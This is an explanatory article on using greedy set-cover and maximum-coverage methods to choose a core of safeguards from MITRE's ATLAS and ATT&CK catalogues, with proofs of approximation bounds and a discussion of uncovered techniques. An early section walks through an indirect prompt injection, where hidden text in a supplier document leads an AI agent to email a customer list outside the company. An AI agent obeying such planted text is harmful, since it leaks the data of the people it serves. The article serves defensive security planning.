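# Choosing a small core of safeguards for AI systems by greedy set cover, and the risk in what stays uncovered

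## Safeguards, attack techniques and the maps between them

Security catalogues describe hundreds of ways to attack computer systems and hundreds of measures against those attacks. An organisation that deploys an AI system, such as an assistant that reads incoming email and acts on it, cannot adopt every measure at once, because each one costs money, takes staff time or causes inconvenience. It has to decide which few to adopt first and work out which attacks they would miss.

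A common way to choose safeguards is to decide how many to adopt, then pick the ones that together address the most known attacks. Computer scientists call this the maximum-coverage problem. It is closely related to the set-cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of safeguards that together address every attack. A simple step-by-step procedure, the greedy rule, gives good approximate answers to both. It needs a list of attacks, a list of safeguards, and a record of which safeguards address which attacks, all of which exist for AI systems. The record is the weakest part because it reduces a complicated judgement about protection to yes or no.

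### Techniques, tactics and safeguards

A *tactic* is an attacker's purpose in one step of an attack, and a *technique* is a catalogued way to achieve it. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a paper on labelling software flaws by the attacks they allow, calls the tactic the "why" of an action and the technique the "how". For example, exfiltration, or getting data out of the victim's systems, is a tactic. One technique for it is to send the data out through a tool that the victim's AI agent controls. Many techniques have sub-techniques.

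A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, detects, limits or repairs an attack. Some catalogues call safeguards mitigations and others call them controls.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools) access to its files and email, and asks it to summarise a supplier's offer. An attacker has added a line to the offer, in white text on a white page, telling the reader to forward the customer list to an outside address. This can work because, according to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, many such systems process instructions and data together, so the model may treat the attacker's text as a trusted instruction. The agent then emails the list to that address. Security researchers call the hidden line an indirect prompt injection.

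One safeguard against this attack limits what an agent may do after it reads outside material. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains the main catalogue of attacks on AI, recommends blocking automatic tool use once untrusted data reaches the model, or asking the user to confirm each use. For actions with serious consequences, it suggests always asking. In the example, the agent would stop before sending the email, and the user would see an odd confirmation request. The safeguard doesn't prevent the injection itself, so the hidden line would still be in the document and could still distort the summary.

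### The catalogues

ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, covers conventional computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques based on real-world observations, and says its users range from small organisations to some of the largest American companies. It has separate parts for enterprise networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems.

The catalogue for AI systems is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK and intends the two to complement each other. According to MITRE's fact sheet, ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, which attack a system to test it. Its entries include poisoning a model's training data, stealing a model through its public interface, and the indirect prompt injection described above. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through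 Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional models of attack remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI opens. They also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases.

The sizes below come from MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for ATT&CK and from the entries in MITRE's own data file for ATLAS.

| Catalogue | Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Safeguards |
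|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK, enterprise | October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 | 44 |
| ATT&CK, mobile | October 2026 | 12 | 78 | 47 | 13 |
| ATT&CK, industrial control | October 2026 | 12 | 78 | 26 | 53 |
| ATLAS | July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 |

By April 2026, MITRE's list of enterprise techniques had grown over six months to 222, while its list of safeguards stayed at 44. MITRE also retires and replaces techniques, which is why *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* had to translate every identifier into a single version before using it. Any figure for how much a set of safeguards covers therefore applies only to a particular release.

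The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the third catalogue, SP 800-53. According to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), US federal bodies generally follow NIST's procedure for managing risk, which calls for safeguards from SP 800-53. The catalogue lists only safeguards, so someone has to connect them to a list of attack techniques from another source. As of April 2025, NIST had not revised SP 800-53 to deal with AI. Kressel and colleagues at MITRE used ATLAS to identify threats to AI systems and picked out the existing safeguards that bear on them.

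### From a map to a table of ones and zeros

A *map* is a table showing which safeguards address which techniques. It has a row for each safeguard and a column for each technique, with 1 where the map records a link and 0 everywhere else. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) represents the map as a relation R ⊆ T × M, where T is the set of techniques in ATLAS and M is the set of its safeguards. R is a set of (technique, safeguard) pairs, and the table entry in row i and column j, a(i, j), is 1 exactly when R contains the pair of technique j and safeguard i.

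This excerpt from the table covers five safeguards and seven techniques from the July 2026 release of ATLAS. The names are in plain words, with MITRE's labels for the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Hidden instructions | Misuse of an agent's tools | Data theft through an agent's tools | Credential theft through an agent's tools | Evading a model | Phishing | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
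| Separating an agent's components (M0032) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Validating an agent's inputs and outputs (M0033) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detecting deepfakes (M0034) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Testing with controlled attacks (M0035) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limiting resources per request (M0036) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Most rows and most columns contain several 1s. Before July 2019, however, each safeguard in ATT&CK matched exactly one technique, according to lmodel, an outside project that documents the structure of ATT&CK's data. Any ten safeguards therefore covered ten techniques, and coverage gave no basis for choosing among them until MITRE let one safeguard address many techniques.

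The remaining terms follow from the table. The *core* is the small set of safeguards that an organisation chooses to adopt first. *Coverage* is the share of techniques that at least one safeguard in the core addresses. The *residue* is the set of techniques that no safeguard in the core addresses, which in the table means the columns with a 0 in every chosen row. For a core S and n techniques in all:

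coverage(S) = (number of columns j with a(i, j) = 1 for some i in S) / n

Coverage counts all techniques equally. If some matter more than others, each technique j can have a *weight* w(j) that measures its importance, usually its likelihood multiplied by the harm it would do. The *weighted residue* is the sum of w(j) over the techniques in the residue.

Take a core that consists of validation and deepfake detection. It covers five of the seven techniques, or 71%, and leaves credential theft and denial of service. Now replace validation with separation of the agent's components. The new core also covers five of seven, but its residue is hidden instructions and denial of service. By coverage the two cores are equal. Suppose, though, that stolen credentials would hurt this organisation five times as much as anything else in the table, so that credential theft has weight 5 and every other technique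 weight 1. The first core then has a weighted residue of 6 and the second a weighted residue of 2. (The weights are invented; the ones and zeros are MITRE's.)

ATLAS does not supply such weights, but it grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Cunningham and Dotter present filtering by these grades as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones. The grades are some evidence of likelihood but not of harm, which depends on what the organisation has to lose.

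Coverage also depends on which columns go into the table. In the full ATLAS map, validation and deepfake detection each link to three top-level techniques. Counting sub-techniques makes validation look slightly broader, with six links against five for deepfake detection, because prompt injection adds three sub-techniques to validation's count and phishing adds two to deepfake detection's. But leaving sub-techniques out can hide gaps, because a safeguard with a 1 for a technique may have a 0 for one of its sub-techniques. MITRE links resource limits to attacks that run up the victim's computing bill, but to only two of the three sub-techniques. The third is running up the bill through sheer number of queries, which a limit on each single request would not stop.

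Some columns may not belong in an organisation's table. The independent explainer *MITRE ATLAS* objects that many of the catalogue's techniques target the training and internals of models. A company that builds on a commercial model through its provider's interface has to leave those to the provider. MITRE tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to (predictive AI, generative AI, agents or general enterprise systems), so the irrelevant columns are easy enough to remove. Removing them can raise or lower coverage even if the safeguards stay the same.

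### What a one means

In lmodel's wording, a 1 in ATT&CK means that the safeguard can "prevent or reduce the effectiveness of" the technique. A safeguard that stops an attack outright therefore gets the same 1 in the table as one that slows the attack somewhat.

MITRE's descriptions of the safeguards in ATLAS show that some offer only partial protection. Limits on how many queries a user may send can raise the time and cost of copying a model or searching for inputs that fool it. But MITRE warns that these limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests, or against attackers who work on a copy of the model offline. Logging what an AI system does helps its owner detect an attack and contain the damage, and may deter attackers who want to stay unseen, but it does not block attacks.

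A 1 also doesn't mean that the safeguard is enough by itself. MITRE says that written guidelines for a generative model, such as a standing instruction to treat retrieved documents as untrusted, are most effective together with guardrails, the filters that check what goes into and comes out of the model. It also says that developers should combine alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour towards chosen values and goals, with both guidelines and guardrails. The table has no way to record such combinations. If guidelines and guardrails both have a 1 against a technique, that technique counts as covered once an organisation adopts the guidelines alone, and a counting rule then gives no credit for adding guardrails against it.

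Testing with controlled attacks is the oddest case. It has 33 links in the July 2026 map, while the other four safeguards in the table above have between four and seven each, but a test doesn't fix the weaknesses it finds. For model copying, for example, MITRE's entry recommends simulating the attack and then setting up authentication, rate limits, output restrictions and monitoring, which are other safeguards, several with their own rows. The 33 links are justified if "testing" includes fixing whatever the tests find, but then adopting this one safeguard could mean adopting much of the catalogue.

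Rows differ in size for other reasons too. The single row for guardrails covers eight kinds, from screening users' prompts to checking the model's claims against trusted sources. A core of five safeguards can therefore be a modest project or a very large one. The table also has no column for the resources each safeguard requires. MITRE notes that requiring a person to approve an agent's actions creates overhead that may weigh against the requirement, and it advises matching the amount of approval to what is at stake.

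A finer scale would fix some of this. Huang and colleagues replace yes or no with a score from 0 to 3. An assessor inspects evidence such as configuration files and build logs and scores each concrete measure. Fixed rules turn those scores into a strength for each ATLAS safeguard, and then into a level from 0 to 3 for how feasible each technique remains. They tested this on five open-source AI projects by raising the scores of a chosen group of measures to the maximum and recalculating. The number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9 in KServe, which serves models to users, and from 0 to 9 in vLLM, which runs language models. The most feasible technique in each project remained as feasible as before, because the measures that mattered for it were not in the chosen group.

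This result is calculated from a set of rules, so it does not establish that real attacks would fail more often. The rules also depend on people's judgement about which concrete measures make up each of MITRE's broad safeguards. The result still illustrates the problem with relying on a core of safeguards, because the calculated defences improved against many techniques but not against the one an attacker would most like to use.

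A 0 means that nobody has recorded a link between the safeguard and the technique. The safeguard may be useless against the technique, or it may help in a way that MITRE's contributors have not yet written down. If a technique's column holds only zeros, no core can cover that technique. MITRE observes that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, such as training a stand-in for the target model on their own machines, and that such techniques are difficult to mitigate.

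Security staff also use the term *residual risk*, which Kressel and colleagues define as the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. It is wider than the residue because it includes both the risk from techniques in the residue and the risk from whatever gets past the safeguards in the core. An organisation with 100% coverage has nothing in the residue, but it could still have a good deal of residual risk if many of the 1s in its map stand for partial protection.

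## The set-cover problem and the greedy rule

An organisation choosing a core usually starts with one fixed requirement or limit. It may want to cover every technique, reach a coverage target, use at most a certain number of safeguards, or stay within a budget. Each of these is a different version of the covering problem, and the same map can give a different answer for each.

### Four versions of the problem

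| Version | Question | Settled in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest full cover (set cover) | What is the smallest core that covers every technique? | Coverage of 100% |
| Maximum coverage | Which k safeguards cover the most techniques? | The number k |
| Partial cover | What is the smallest core that reaches a target share? | The target |
| Budgeted maximum coverage | Which safeguards cover the most techniques without costing more than B in total? | The budget B |

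To state these exactly, number the safeguards from 1 to m and the techniques from 1 to n, and let a(i, j) be the map's entry for safeguard i and technique j, as before. Let x(i) be 1 if the core includes safeguard i and 0 if it does not. Σᵢ means a sum over all safeguards and Σⱼ a sum over all techniques. The smallest full cover is then the solution of an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

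- minimise Σᵢ x(i)
- subject to Σᵢ a(i, j)·x(i) ≥ 1 for every technique j
- with every x(i) equal to 0 or 1

The sum in the second line is the number of chosen safeguards that address technique j, and the constraint requires at least one.

Maximum coverage needs a second set of unknowns. Let y(j) be 1 if technique j counts as covered and 0 otherwise:

- maximise Σⱼ y(j)
- subject to y(j) ≤ Σᵢ a(i, j)·x(i) for every technique j
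- and Σᵢ x(i) ≤ k
- with every x(i) and y(j) equal to 0 or 1

The first constraint forces y(j) to 0 whenever nothing in the core addresses technique j. Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) use a program of this form in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* to decide which public sources of threat intelligence a defender should follow. The rows are classes of sources, such as government alerts and malware databases, and the columns are 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024.

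Partial cover keeps the y(j) and the constraint linking them to the x(i), but minimises Σᵢ x(i) subject to Σⱼ y(j) ≥ b, where b is the target share times n, rounded up. Gandhi, Khuller and Srinivasan (2004), in *Approximation algorithms for partial covering problems*, describe it as covering a desired number of elements instead of all of them. If b equals n, the problem is the smallest full cover again.

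The budgeted version gives each safeguard a cost c(i) and replaces the limit on the number of safeguards with a budget B, so that Σᵢ c(i)·x(i) ≤ B. Krumke, Marathe and colleagues (2002) also weight the elements in *Budgeted Maximum Graph Coverage*, and note that the problem reduces to maximum coverage when every cost is 1. Zheng, Albert and colleagues (2019) built on this version in *A budgeted maximum multiple coverage model for cybersecurity planning and management* to plan spending on the security of the US government's IT supply chain. Their safeguards range from tamper protection for hardware to better staff training, and several may cover the same weakness.

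Full cover is impossible if a column of the map holds only zeros, and the usual remedy is to delete that column. *KEVGraph* (Omondi, 2026) applied set cover to repairing known software flaws, with upgrades as the rows and flaws as the columns. The main data set had 1,046 flaws from 924 JavaScript projects. No fix was available for 109 of the flaws, so Omondi left them out and planned for the other 937. A plan that covers all 937 therefore covers 90% of the flaws found.

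All four versions are NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves every large instance in reasonable time. Maps of safeguards are often too small for this to matter. The 37 safeguards in ATLAS allow 435,897 cores of five, and an ordinary computer can check them all. Choosing ten safeguards from 300 would allow more than 10¹⁸ cores, but good solvers rule out most combinations without examining each one. Omondi's solver found a provably smallest plan from 2,741 possible upgrades in under 130 milliseconds, while the greedy program took 4.4 seconds.

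On maps of this size, the greedy rule is attractive mainly because it produces an order of adoption, and its speed matters little. Each core adds one safeguard to the previous core, and anyone can check by hand why that safeguard came next.

### The greedy rule

The rule for safeguards of equal cost is:

1. Start with an empty core S.
2. For each safeguard i outside S, count the techniques that i addresses and that nothing in S addresses. This number is the gain of i, written gain(i | S).
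3. Add the safeguard with the largest gain to S. If several tie for the largest, use a tie-breaking rule chosen beforehand.
4. Go back to step 2. Stop when S contains k safeguards, when coverage reaches the target, or when no remaining safeguard has a gain above zero.

The fourteen-technique example shows how this can go wrong. It is an invented map with techniques a1 to a7 and b1 to b7, and five safeguards:

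| Safeguard | Techniques it addresses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| P | a1–a7 | 7 |
| Q | b1–b7 | 7 |
| X | a1–a4, b1–b4 | 8 |
| Y | a5, a6, b5, b6 | 4 |
| Z | a7, b7 | 2 |

The gains at each step of the greedy rule are:

| Step | P | Q | X | Y | Z | Greedy adds | Covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 | X | 8 of 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | Y | 12 of 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 | Z | 14 of 14 |

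The greedy rule needs three safeguards for full coverage, but the optimum is two, because P and Q together cover everything and no single safeguard does. If the organisation can adopt only two safeguards, the greedy rule selects X and Y, which cover 12 of the 14 techniques (86%) and leave a7 and b7 in the residue.

The greedy rule goes wrong at the first step, where it picks X because X covers one more technique than P or Q. X covers four techniques from each group, so neither P nor Q then adds enough new ones to be picked at a later step. The greedy rule never removes a safeguard it has added. Removing redundant safeguards at the end would not help either, because each of X, Y and Z covers techniques that the other two miss.

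X is still the best choice for an organisation that will adopt only one safeguard, but the best pair is P and Q, so no order of adoption is best at both sizes. An organisation firmly committed to adopting two should start with P or Q and accept slightly lower coverage until it adds the other. If funding for the second is doubtful, starting with X is reasonable.

The example is built to mislead the greedy rule, and real maps can be kinder. Omondi's greedy plan needed 417 upgrades to cover all 937 fixable flaws, exactly the minimum that the solver found. Emeksiz and colleagues compared greedy with an exhaustive search over eight classes of sources, and greedy matched the optimum at every size. Its first pick, the published research of security vendors, covered 42 of the 54 attacks. The next four picks brought the total to 50, 52, 53 and 54. (These are sources of information and not safeguards,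 and an attack counts as covered even if the source reported on it only afterwards.)

Even when the greedy rule matches the optimum, which techniques stay uncovered can depend on how it breaks ties. At the third pick in that study, a public malware database tied with the class of sources that contains the US cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws and its joint advisories. Each added two attacks, and either choice gave a set of three that covered 96.3% of the attacks. The tie-breaking rule favoured the malware database because sources of its type had raised no alarms over flaws that led to no known attack. The resulting set missed the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American processor of medical claims, although the agency had issued a relevant advisory 64 days earlier.

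### Safeguards with different costs

When safeguards differ in cost, the greedy rule ranks them by gain per unit of cost. Step 2 calculates gain(i | S) / c(i) for each safeguard that fits within the remaining budget, and Step 3 adds the one with the highest ratio. The process ends when no safeguard that fits within the remaining budget adds anything.

This version can fail badly. Suppose only P and Z from the example are available, P costs 7, Z costs 1, and the budget is 7. P covers one technique per unit of cost and Z covers two, so the rule picks Z first. The remaining budget of 6 is too small for P, so the organisation covers two techniques when it could have covered seven. If P instead covered 1,000 techniques at a cost of 1,000, and the budget were also 1,000, the rule would still pick Z first and cover only two. As P and the budget grow together, the result becomes an arbitrarily small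 fraction of the optimum.

The classical remedy is to compare the greedy core with the best single affordable safeguard and take the better one. Khuller, Moss and Naor (1999), in *The budgeted maximum coverage problem*, analysed this method for coverage problems, according to the history in Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β\*≈0.42944*. In the example, Z covers two techniques and P covers seven, so the organisation buys P.

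The comparison protects against leaving out one valuable safeguard, but less well against leaving out one of a pair. If Q is added to the list at a cost of 7 and the budget is raised to 14, the rule again selects Z first, then P, which leaves 6, too little for Q. This core covers 8 of the 14 techniques and the best single safeguard covers 7, so the comparison changes nothing, even though P and Q together cost exactly 14 and cover everything. The worst cases that Baliga and colleagues construct also have two large safeguards, and many cheap ones that use up the budget while covering small parts of what the large ones would cover.

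If the safeguard with the best ratio does not fit the remaining budget, Baliga and colleagues advise skipping it and carrying on, because stopping there weakens the guarantee. The final comparison should use the best single safeguard that the full budget allows, not just the one that was skipped. They also show that the rule must divide by the cost itself. Dividing by its square root can favour one expensive safeguard that fills the budget and covers little, and dividing by its square can favour many low-cost safeguards that together do the same.

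The worst case for the greedy rule requires it to miss a safeguard that costs about 44% of the budget or more. An organisation choosing among many modestly priced measures is therefore at less risk of this than one choosing between a complete redesign of its AI agent and a handful of cheap filters.

### Ranking and clustering

A common shortcut is to count how many techniques each safeguard covers alone, sort the safeguards by that number and take the top k. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) defines this count as the "technique coverage" of a control. The score describes a single control fairly, but using it to choose several counts a technique again for each additional control that addresses it.

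In the fourteen-technique example, ranking picks X and then P or Q. X and P have 15 links between them but cover only 11 techniques, because both address a1 to a4. The greedy rule picks Y second because all four of its techniques are new, even though Y ranks fourth of the five safeguards by total count. The overlap would be much worse if the catalogue also listed a sixth safeguard with exactly the same links as X. Ranking would pick both and cover only 8 of the 14 techniques. The greedy rule would give the duplicate a gain of zero once it had picked X.

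The two methods differ only because of overlap. If every technique has exactly one safeguard, no safeguard's gain changes as others are chosen, and both methods give the same core, as they would have on the ATT&CK map before 2019. Omondi had the same problem with one upgrade per package, because each flaw appeared in a single row and every planning method chose the same set. Omondi then listed a separate upgrade for each installed version of a package so that the methods could choose differently. A 1 in that map can therefore overstate coverage, since a flaw counts as covered once the plan upgrades one affected version, even if other projects still run another affected version.

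The sources that Emeksiz and colleagues studied overlapped considerably. Alerts from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, covered 15 attacks on their own but added only 8 to those already covered by vendor research. Even so, ranking sources by individual coverage would have done as well as greedy at three picks, because it would have put the US agency's exploited-flaw list and advisories third, for the same total of 52 attacks. Emeksiz and colleagues report that greedy beat three randomly chosen sources by 39.8 percentage points on average, but random choice is a weak baseline.

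Ranking can even do better than the greedy rule. With three picks in the fourteen-technique example, it takes X, P and Q. P and Q make X redundant, and an organisation that drops X has the optimum that the greedy rule missed. Skipping or dropping redundant choices removes much of the waste in a ranking. In Omondi's data, a plan that sorted upgrades by the severity of the flaws and skipped any that added nothing needed 419 upgrades, two more than the minimum. Upgrades in random order, with the same skipping, needed about 495 on average. Skipping matters less to an organisation that can adopt only the first few items, because those items may overlap heavily without any being wholly redundant.

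Clustering is meant to avoid overlap directly, by sorting safeguards with similar rows into groups and taking one from each. Similarity could be the number of techniques two safeguards share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. This is 4/11 for P and X, and 2/9 for Q and Y. A standard procedure that repeatedly merges the groups with the highest average similarity could put P with X, then Q with Y, and leave Z alone. Taking the broadest safeguard from each group gives X, Q and Z, which cover 12 techniques and miss a5 and a6. The greedy rule covers all 14 techniques, also with three safeguards.

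Picking P instead of X from the first group would have made the optimum possible with the same groups. But similarity between safeguards doesn't show which techniques remain uncovered, so it gives no reason to prefer P. Clustering helps to spot duplicates and makes a long catalogue easier to read, but a safeguard can resemble one already in the core and still be the only one that addresses some technique.

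### How partial cover picks its exceptions

A target such as 85% sets how many techniques the core may miss but not which ones. That depends on the method used to solve the problem, which tends to leave techniques uncovered when doing so reduces the number of safeguards needed.

This freedom is harmless in some of the problems for which computer scientists developed partial cover. Amini, Fomin and Saurabh (2011) explain that real data often contains errors, or outliers, and that the method can discard a small number of them. If a few points on a map are faulty measurements, it makes sense not to spend money building something to reach them. But a technique that few safeguards address is not a data error, and while it may be rare and harmless, it may also be a serious attack for which nobody has found a broad defence.

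In the fourteen-technique example, a target of 85% requires covering 12 techniques. Greedy stops after choosing X and Y, which leaves a7 and b7 as exceptions. The map does not record how much harm either technique would do. They are left over because covering them after X and Y would take another safeguard for only two techniques. The two safeguards P and Q would also meet the target and would leave nothing uncovered, but the two cores are equally good under partial cover because coverage beyond the target does not count.

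The same thing happens with MITRE's own ones and zeros in the ATLAS excerpt of five safeguards and seven techniques. The greedy rule first adds testing with controlled attacks, which covers four techniques, and then separation of an agent's components, which covers two more. Six of seven is enough for a target of 85%, so the rule stops with phishing uncovered, although few security teams would choose to ignore that attack. Only deepfake detection addresses phishing in the excerpt, and by that stage it would cover no other new technique.

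The greedy rule tends to leave a technique uncovered when few safeguards address it, or when those safeguards cover little else. Such a technique may still be harmful, and it may have few safeguards because it is hard to stop.

Five of the fixable flaws in Omondi's study were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The greedy program chose upgrades by the number of flaws they fixed and used the list only to break ties. It covered three of the five by step 4 but did not cover all five until step 155. An organisation that stopped before then would have left open at least one flaw that attackers were already using. The solver's plan, which Omondi ordered to favour exploited flaws, covered all five in four steps. After five upgrades, though, it had covered 8.1% of all fixable flaws, against 11.2% for greedy. Sorting by severity was no substitute for knowing which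 flaws attackers used, since it reached the first of the five at step 18 and the last at step 251.

One way to restrict the exceptions is to set a separate target for each group of techniques. Bajpai, Chekuri and Kulkarni (2025) study this version in *Covering a Few Submodular Constraints and Applications*. Each group U(r) has its own requirement b(r), and the aim is to meet every requirement at the lowest cost. An organisation could require full coverage of the techniques it fears most and 80% coverage of the rest, or set a minimum for each tactic so that no stage of an attack goes undefended. In the fourteen-technique example, suppose the organisation keeps its overall target of 12 but also requires both a7 and b7. The pair X and Y no longer qualifies, and the only pair that does is P and Q. Weights can express the same preference by degree. Either way, somebody has to judge how much each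 technique matters before running the algorithm.

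## How close greedy comes to the best possible set

In the fourteen-technique example, the greedy rule used three safeguards where two were enough, and the gap grows in larger versions of the example. X, Y and Z cover 8, 4 and 2 techniques, half of them from each group. A larger version adds eight techniques to each group. P and Q each cover the new techniques in their own group, and a new safeguard, W, covers all 16 new techniques. P and Q now cover 15 techniques each, so the greedy rule picks W first, then X, Y and Z as before. It uses four safeguards, although two are still enough. If the pattern continues to 1,022 techniques, the greedy rule uses nine.

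No fixed factor therefore limits how much larger the greedy set can be than the best possible one. But the worst-case ratio between their sizes grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of techniques, and the proof is short.

### Full cover: charging each technique a price

If a full cover exists, the greedy rule uses at most H(d) times as many safeguards as the smallest full cover, where d is the largest number of techniques that any one safeguard addresses and H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d. Johnson and Lovász proved this in the 1970s for safeguards of equal cost, and *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem* (Chvátal, 1979) extended it to unequal costs.

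The proof counts each safeguard as 1 and splits that 1 equally among the techniques the safeguard newly covers. If the greedy rule adds a safeguard that covers eight new techniques, each of them gets a share of 1/8. The shares from each safeguard add up to 1, so the shares of all the techniques add up to the number of safeguards in the greedy core.

Each technique has a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of techniques newly covered by the greedy pick that covers it. Now take any safeguard T from the optimum, and list its techniques in the order the greedy rule covers them. Just before the rule covers the last one, T could still cover at least one new technique. The rule picks the safeguard with the largest gain, so its pick also covers at least one, and the last technique's weight is at most 1. Just before the rule covers the second-last, T could still cover at least two, so that weight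 is at most 1/2. The third-last has a weight of at most 1/3, and so on back to the start of the list. The weights of T's techniques therefore add up to at most H(d).

Together, the safeguards in the optimum cover every technique, so adding up their totals counts each technique's price at least once. Each total is at most H(d), so the sum of all prices is at most H(d) times the size of the optimum. That sum equals the size of the greedy core, so the greedy core is at most H(d) times as large as the optimum.

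In the fourteen-technique example, X gives eight techniques a share of 1/8 each, Y gives four a share of 1/4, and Z gives two a share of 1/2. The shares of P's techniques add up to 4/8 + 2/4 + 1/2 = 1.5, and so do those of Q's, for a total of 3. The largest safeguard covers eight techniques and H(8) is about 2.72, so by the theorem the greedy rule uses at most 2 × 2.72, or about 5.4, safeguards, which means no more than five, and here it used three.

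H(d) is at most 1 + ln d, where ln is the natural logarithm, so doubling the size of the largest safeguard adds about 0.7 to the factor. If the longest row in a map had 33 links, as many as MITRE gives to testing with controlled attacks, the factor would be about 4.1. *Verified Approximation Algorithms* (2021) contains a computer-checked version of the proof.

With unequal costs, the greedy rule can come this close to the limit. *New Greedy Heuristics For Set Cover and Set Packing* (2013) describes such a case, restated here for safeguards. One broad product covers all 14 techniques and costs 1.01. Fourteen narrow tools cover one technique each, at costs of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/14. The cheapest tool covers 14 techniques per unit of cost and the product slightly fewer, so the rule selects the tool. The product would now add only 13 techniques, which makes it slightly worse value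 than the next tool. This repeats until the organisation has bought all 14 tools at a total cost of 3.25.

Security teams will not always pick the safeguard with the largest gain, since it may be awkward to install. The price argument still works in that case. *The covert set-cover problem with application to Network Discovery* (2012) shows that if every pick has at least a fraction θ of the largest available gain, the prices and the guaranteed bound rise by a factor of at most 1/θ. For a team whose picks always have at least 80% of the largest gain, the bound rises by a quarter.

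### A fixed number of safeguards

If an organisation can adopt only k safeguards, choosing them greedily covers at least a share 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of what the best k safeguards cover, as Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher showed in 1978. This guaranteed share falls as k grows but stays above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

| Safeguards in the core (k) | Guaranteed share of the best coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
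| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 67.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% |
| any number | 63.2% |

For the proof, let C be the number of techniques that the best k safeguards cover, and suppose the greedy rule has covered g techniques so far. Together, the best k safeguards cover at least C − g techniques that are still uncovered, so at least one of them covers at least (C − g)/k of these. The greedy rule's next pick covers at least as many. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap C − g. The gap starts at C, so after k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times C.

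With k = 2 in the example, C is 14, because P and Q together cover everything. By the proof, the gap is at most 7 after the first step and at most 3.5 after the second, so the greedy rule must cover at least 11 techniques. In fact, choosing X leaves a gap of 6, and adding Y reduces it to 2.

The argument requires only that coverage be *submodular*, meaning that a safeguard adds no more to a larger core than to a smaller core within it. It also holds if techniques are weighted, and it extends to some models of safeguards that only partly work, but not to aims such as limiting the worst case. The guarantee is weaker when safeguards differ in cost. Baliga and colleagues put the exact guarantee at about 43% for the greedy rule combined with the best single affordable safeguard.

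The same reasoning gives a better guarantee for a particular map once the greedy rule has run. No set of k safeguards can cover more than the greedy core covers plus the k largest gains that individual safeguards could still add. In the study of threat-intelligence sources by Emeksiz and colleagues, the first two picks covered 50 of the 54 attacks, and the best remaining sources would each have added two. No pair of sources could therefore cover more than 54, so the greedy pair covers at least 50/54, or 92.6%, of what the best pair covers. The general theorem guarantees only 75% for two picks.

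### Why the last techniques cost the most

A safeguard's gain never increases as the core grows, so each greedy pick covers at most as many new techniques as the one before it, and the prices in the price argument never fall. Among the threat-intelligence sources, the first pick covered 42 attacks at a price of 1/42 each, while the last two covered one attack each at a price of 1. Greedy used three of the five sources to cover the final four attacks.

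The shrinking gap shows how long this tail can get. Suppose that some set of k safeguards covers every technique. Each greedy step then leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the residue from the step before, so after t steps the uncovered share is at most (1 − 1/k)^t, which is less than e^(−t/k). *Fractional coverings, greedy coverings, and rectifier networks* (2015) uses the same kind of steady shrinkage to bound the size of greedy covers. To be sure of leaving no more than a share ε, it is enough to take

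t ≥ k · ln(1/ε)

For k = 5, rounded up to whole safeguards, this gives:

| Share left uncovered (ε) | Greedy needs at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 safeguards |
| 20% | 9 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 1% | 24 |

If five well-chosen safeguards could cover every technique, the greedy rule may need up to 15 to reduce the uncovered share to 5%. (The unrounded expression (4/5)^t gives 14.) Each further halving of that share can take another three or four safeguards, even when it covers only a few more techniques. On a map of 100 techniques, 24 safeguards are enough for full coverage, because the upper bound on the number left uncovered is then below one.

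These are worst-case limits. In the threat-intelligence study, the theorem guaranteed that five greedy picks would cover at least 37 attacks, and they covered all 54. An organisation can conclude from the formula that quickly reaching 80% coverage gives little indication of how many more safeguards the last 20% will need.

### Limits on every fast method

No quick procedure can beat these factors for large maps in general, unless P = NP. "Quick" here means that the procedure runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose proposed answers it can quickly check, and few computer scientists believe that.

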